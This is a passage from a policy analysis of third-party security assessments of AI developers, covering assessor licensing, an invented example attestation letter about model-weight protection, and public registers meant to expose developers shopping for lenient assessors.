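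Those who favour licensing reply that the government can withdraw the licence of an assessor that fails to secure the required outcomes. They also expect competition to produce better ways of measuring safety. According to Scholl, Freedman adds that expert assessors could separate the facts from the politics of how to respond. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a stronger version, in which the private body could also penalise the developer. Brundage and colleagues, who support private assessors under public oversight, argue that governments may lack the expertise and speed to do the work alone. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, said in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California had to act because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so".

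These are good reasons to want private assessors, but only the threat of losing a licence gives an assessor a reason to be strict. That threat has a poor record in security testing, where Murdoch and colleagues knew of no licensed laboratory that had ever lost its licence. A licence can still help by setting a minimum standard. In the earlier example, three honest assessors catch flaws 90%, 70% and 50% of the time, so refusing a licence to the most lenient would cut a flawed company's best chance of passing from 50% to 30%. The agency would first have to identify the most lenient assessor, which it could do by giving each one a system with planted flaws, as Rahaman and colleagues did with payment-card scanners. SB 813's minimum criteria cover methods, expertise and conflicts of interest, but do not include such a test.

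Scholl's criticism applies less well to the law that California passed. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which records the bill's drafts, shows that under an early version, courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care. The final law treats an audit only as relevant evidence. A developer therefore gains less from an easily obtained certificate, but also has less reason to hire an assessor at all.

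Random assignment also conflicts less with competition than he suggests. Assessors who cannot win clients don't need to impress them, but randomly assigned auditors in Gujarat earned more when their readings were more accurate, so they still competed on accuracy. The difficulty in AI security is finding someone who can check the assessors' findings.

### What a letter could state

A developer that publishes a confidential attestation can make opinion shopping easier to notice without waiting for these reforms. Brundage and colleagues accept that the details of an assessment's scope must often stay private, but say readers need to know who did the work, when, why and how. The letter below, which uses invented names, applies the evidence on financial audits and security testing to the running example of a developer that wants to vouch for the protection of its model weights. No existing standard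 prescribes a letter like this, and nobody has tried it.

> In our opinion, the developer's protection of its model weights met the standard from 1 January to 30 June 2029. This is Elm Security's first year as assessor. Ana Ruiz led the work and signs this letter. Oak Laboratories was the assessor for the previous two years. The public register shows two engagements for this period: Oak's, which began in January, and ours, which began in April. The developer ended Oak's engagement in March, after 31 days and before Oak reached a conclusion. The developer gave cost as the reason, which Oak disputes. The board's security committee appointed us from its own list of four firms. We expect the developer to provide 22% of our income this year, and we do no other work for it. The scope covered every place where the developer keeps the weights, and we spent 45 days on the work, which included trying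 to copy them. The developer refused one test that we considered necessary. Our opinion did not change after the developer read our draft.

The opening sentence, which is all the original one-page letter contained, would reassure most readers. The rest gives them good reason to ask questions, because the developer dismissed an assessor partway through its work, the two disagree about why, and the new assessor could not do everything it wanted. None of this proves that the weights are badly protected, since Oak may have been expensive and resentful about losing the contract.

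A thief would learn little from the letter, because it does not identify the systems that hold the weights, the methods Elm used or the test the developer refused. The full report, which goes to the board's committee, would name the test.

| Line in the letter | Shopping it can expose | Shopping it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor, lead assessor and years in post | A quiet change of firm or of lead assessor | Keeping a lenient assessor, since a long tenure has many causes |
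| Predecessor, and who ended the engagement and why | Dismissing a strict assessor | A change made before any dispute arose |
| Who made the appointment, and from whose list | Managers picking a lenient assessor | A committee that follows the managers' wishes |
| Share of the assessor's income, and other business | Pressure through fees | Pressure through access, or hopes of future work |
| Scope, days worked and tests refused | Narrowing the examination | Tests the assessor gave up asking for |
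| Whether the opinion changed after the draft | Pressure on a finished draft | Pressure before the assessor wrote anything down |
| Every engagement begun in the period | Trying several assessors in private | Choosing the most lenient assessor at the start |

Several of these lines depend on the previous assessor being free to speak. If Oak's contract forbids it to disclose that it worked for the developer, the developer can give any reason it likes for the change. A standard contract could let every assessor confirm the dates of its work, say who ended it, and state whether it agrees with the reason given. Former auditors of listed companies in the United States already do something similar in letters that the companies file. An assessor that insisted on this clause might lose some business, so the clause would work best if all the respected assessors adopted it together.

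The line on income could be misleading on its own. METR takes no money from developers, so it would report 0%, yet it has acknowledged that its need for access encourages it to maintain good relations with them. An unpaid assessor could also state in its letter how many of its projects in the past year relied on access that the developer could have refused.

Changes to the draft are not always a sign of weakness. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a chance to correct factual errors, and a company that shows its assessor an overlooked control has done nothing wrong. They also want the record to include the company's objections and the assessor's response. In a confidential attestation, that record would go to the committee, and the letter would state only whether the opinion had changed.

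No statement in an attestation letter reliably reveals that a developer threatened to replace its assessor. If a developer hints that it may look for a cheaper assessor and the current one becomes more accommodating, every statement in a reassuring letter could still be true. The best protection is probably a longer appointment that the developer can end only on stated grounds, similar to the limits on dismissing auditors in EU law. The letter could state the length of the appointment and those grounds.

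### Registering engagements before work starts

A list of engagements is useful only if the developer cannot leave out embarrassing ones, so the assessor should enter each engagement in a public register before receiving any access. Brundage and colleagues recommend a related practice for evaluation plans, in which assessors record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see results, as scientists do when they preregister a study. Registering the engagement itself would also reveal work that never produced a letter.

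An entry would list the developer, the assessor, the standard, the period under review and the starting date. The assessor could also deposit a digital fingerprint of the full scope document, a code computed from the text that changes if the text is altered. The code would not reveal the scope, but a board member or regulator who later obtained the document could use the code to check whether the developer had narrowed the scope after work began. When the engagement ended, the assessor would record its conclusion, or that it had reached none, and who had ended the work.

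How an engagement ended matters nearly as much as whether it took place. In the earlier example, 400 of 1,000 companies are flawed. A flawed company passes any one assessment 30% of the time, and a sound company passes 95% of the time. Suppose also that 10% of first engagements end early for an innocent reason, such as a scheduling conflict, and that every company without a clean letter tries one more assessor.

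| What the register shows about a company with a clean letter | Letters that are false |
|---|---|
| No earlier engagement | 17% |
| One earlier engagement, with no record of how it ended | 51% |
| One earlier engagement that ended for an innocent reason | 17% |
| One earlier engagement that ended in an adverse conclusion | 75% |

A record of how each engagement ended would help readers distinguish developers that stopped for innocent reasons from those that failed, and treat the innocent developers' letters like any other. But a developer that expected to fail would end the engagement early and claim an innocent reason, so the entry should also show how many days the assessor had worked and whether the assessor accepts the reason.

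Developers could get around the register in other ways. One might pay an assessor for "advice" on its readiness and register an engagement only if the assessor's view is favorable. If the register included all paid work against the same standard, it would prevent this, but it would also record honest preparation, which makes systems safer. A reasonable compromise is to list such work separately from formal assessments. A developer could still informally ask several firms how they interpret a vague requirement. These conversations would not appear in the register, and a rule against them would be impossible to enforce.

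Readers of the register could not tell at first which assessors are lenient. In the example of the three honest assessors, and with the same mix of flawed and sound companies, the strictest would pass 61% of its clients and the most lenient 77%. A reader would need about 65 results from each to tell these rates apart with reasonable confidence. An assessor that examined each of the accord's six signatories once a year would take almost 11 years to produce that many. Testing assessors with planted flaws would identify the lenient ones much sooner.

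Nobody runs a register of this kind for AI security. California's register will list assessors but not their engagements, though its registration numbers would make it easier to link assessors to engagements. Brundage and colleagues propose a public tracker that would show each company's lead assessor and recent conclusions. The tracker would show a change of assessor once both assessors had published something, but it would need an extra entry at the start of each engagement to show engagements that a developer abandoned.

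A register might also lead developers to hire a more lenient assessor from the start, or none at all, because they would know that an abandoned engagement would become public. They can go without an assessor as long as attestation is voluntary. In Illinois, developers covered by the Act will need an assessor every year from 2028, so a register would have its best chance of working there.
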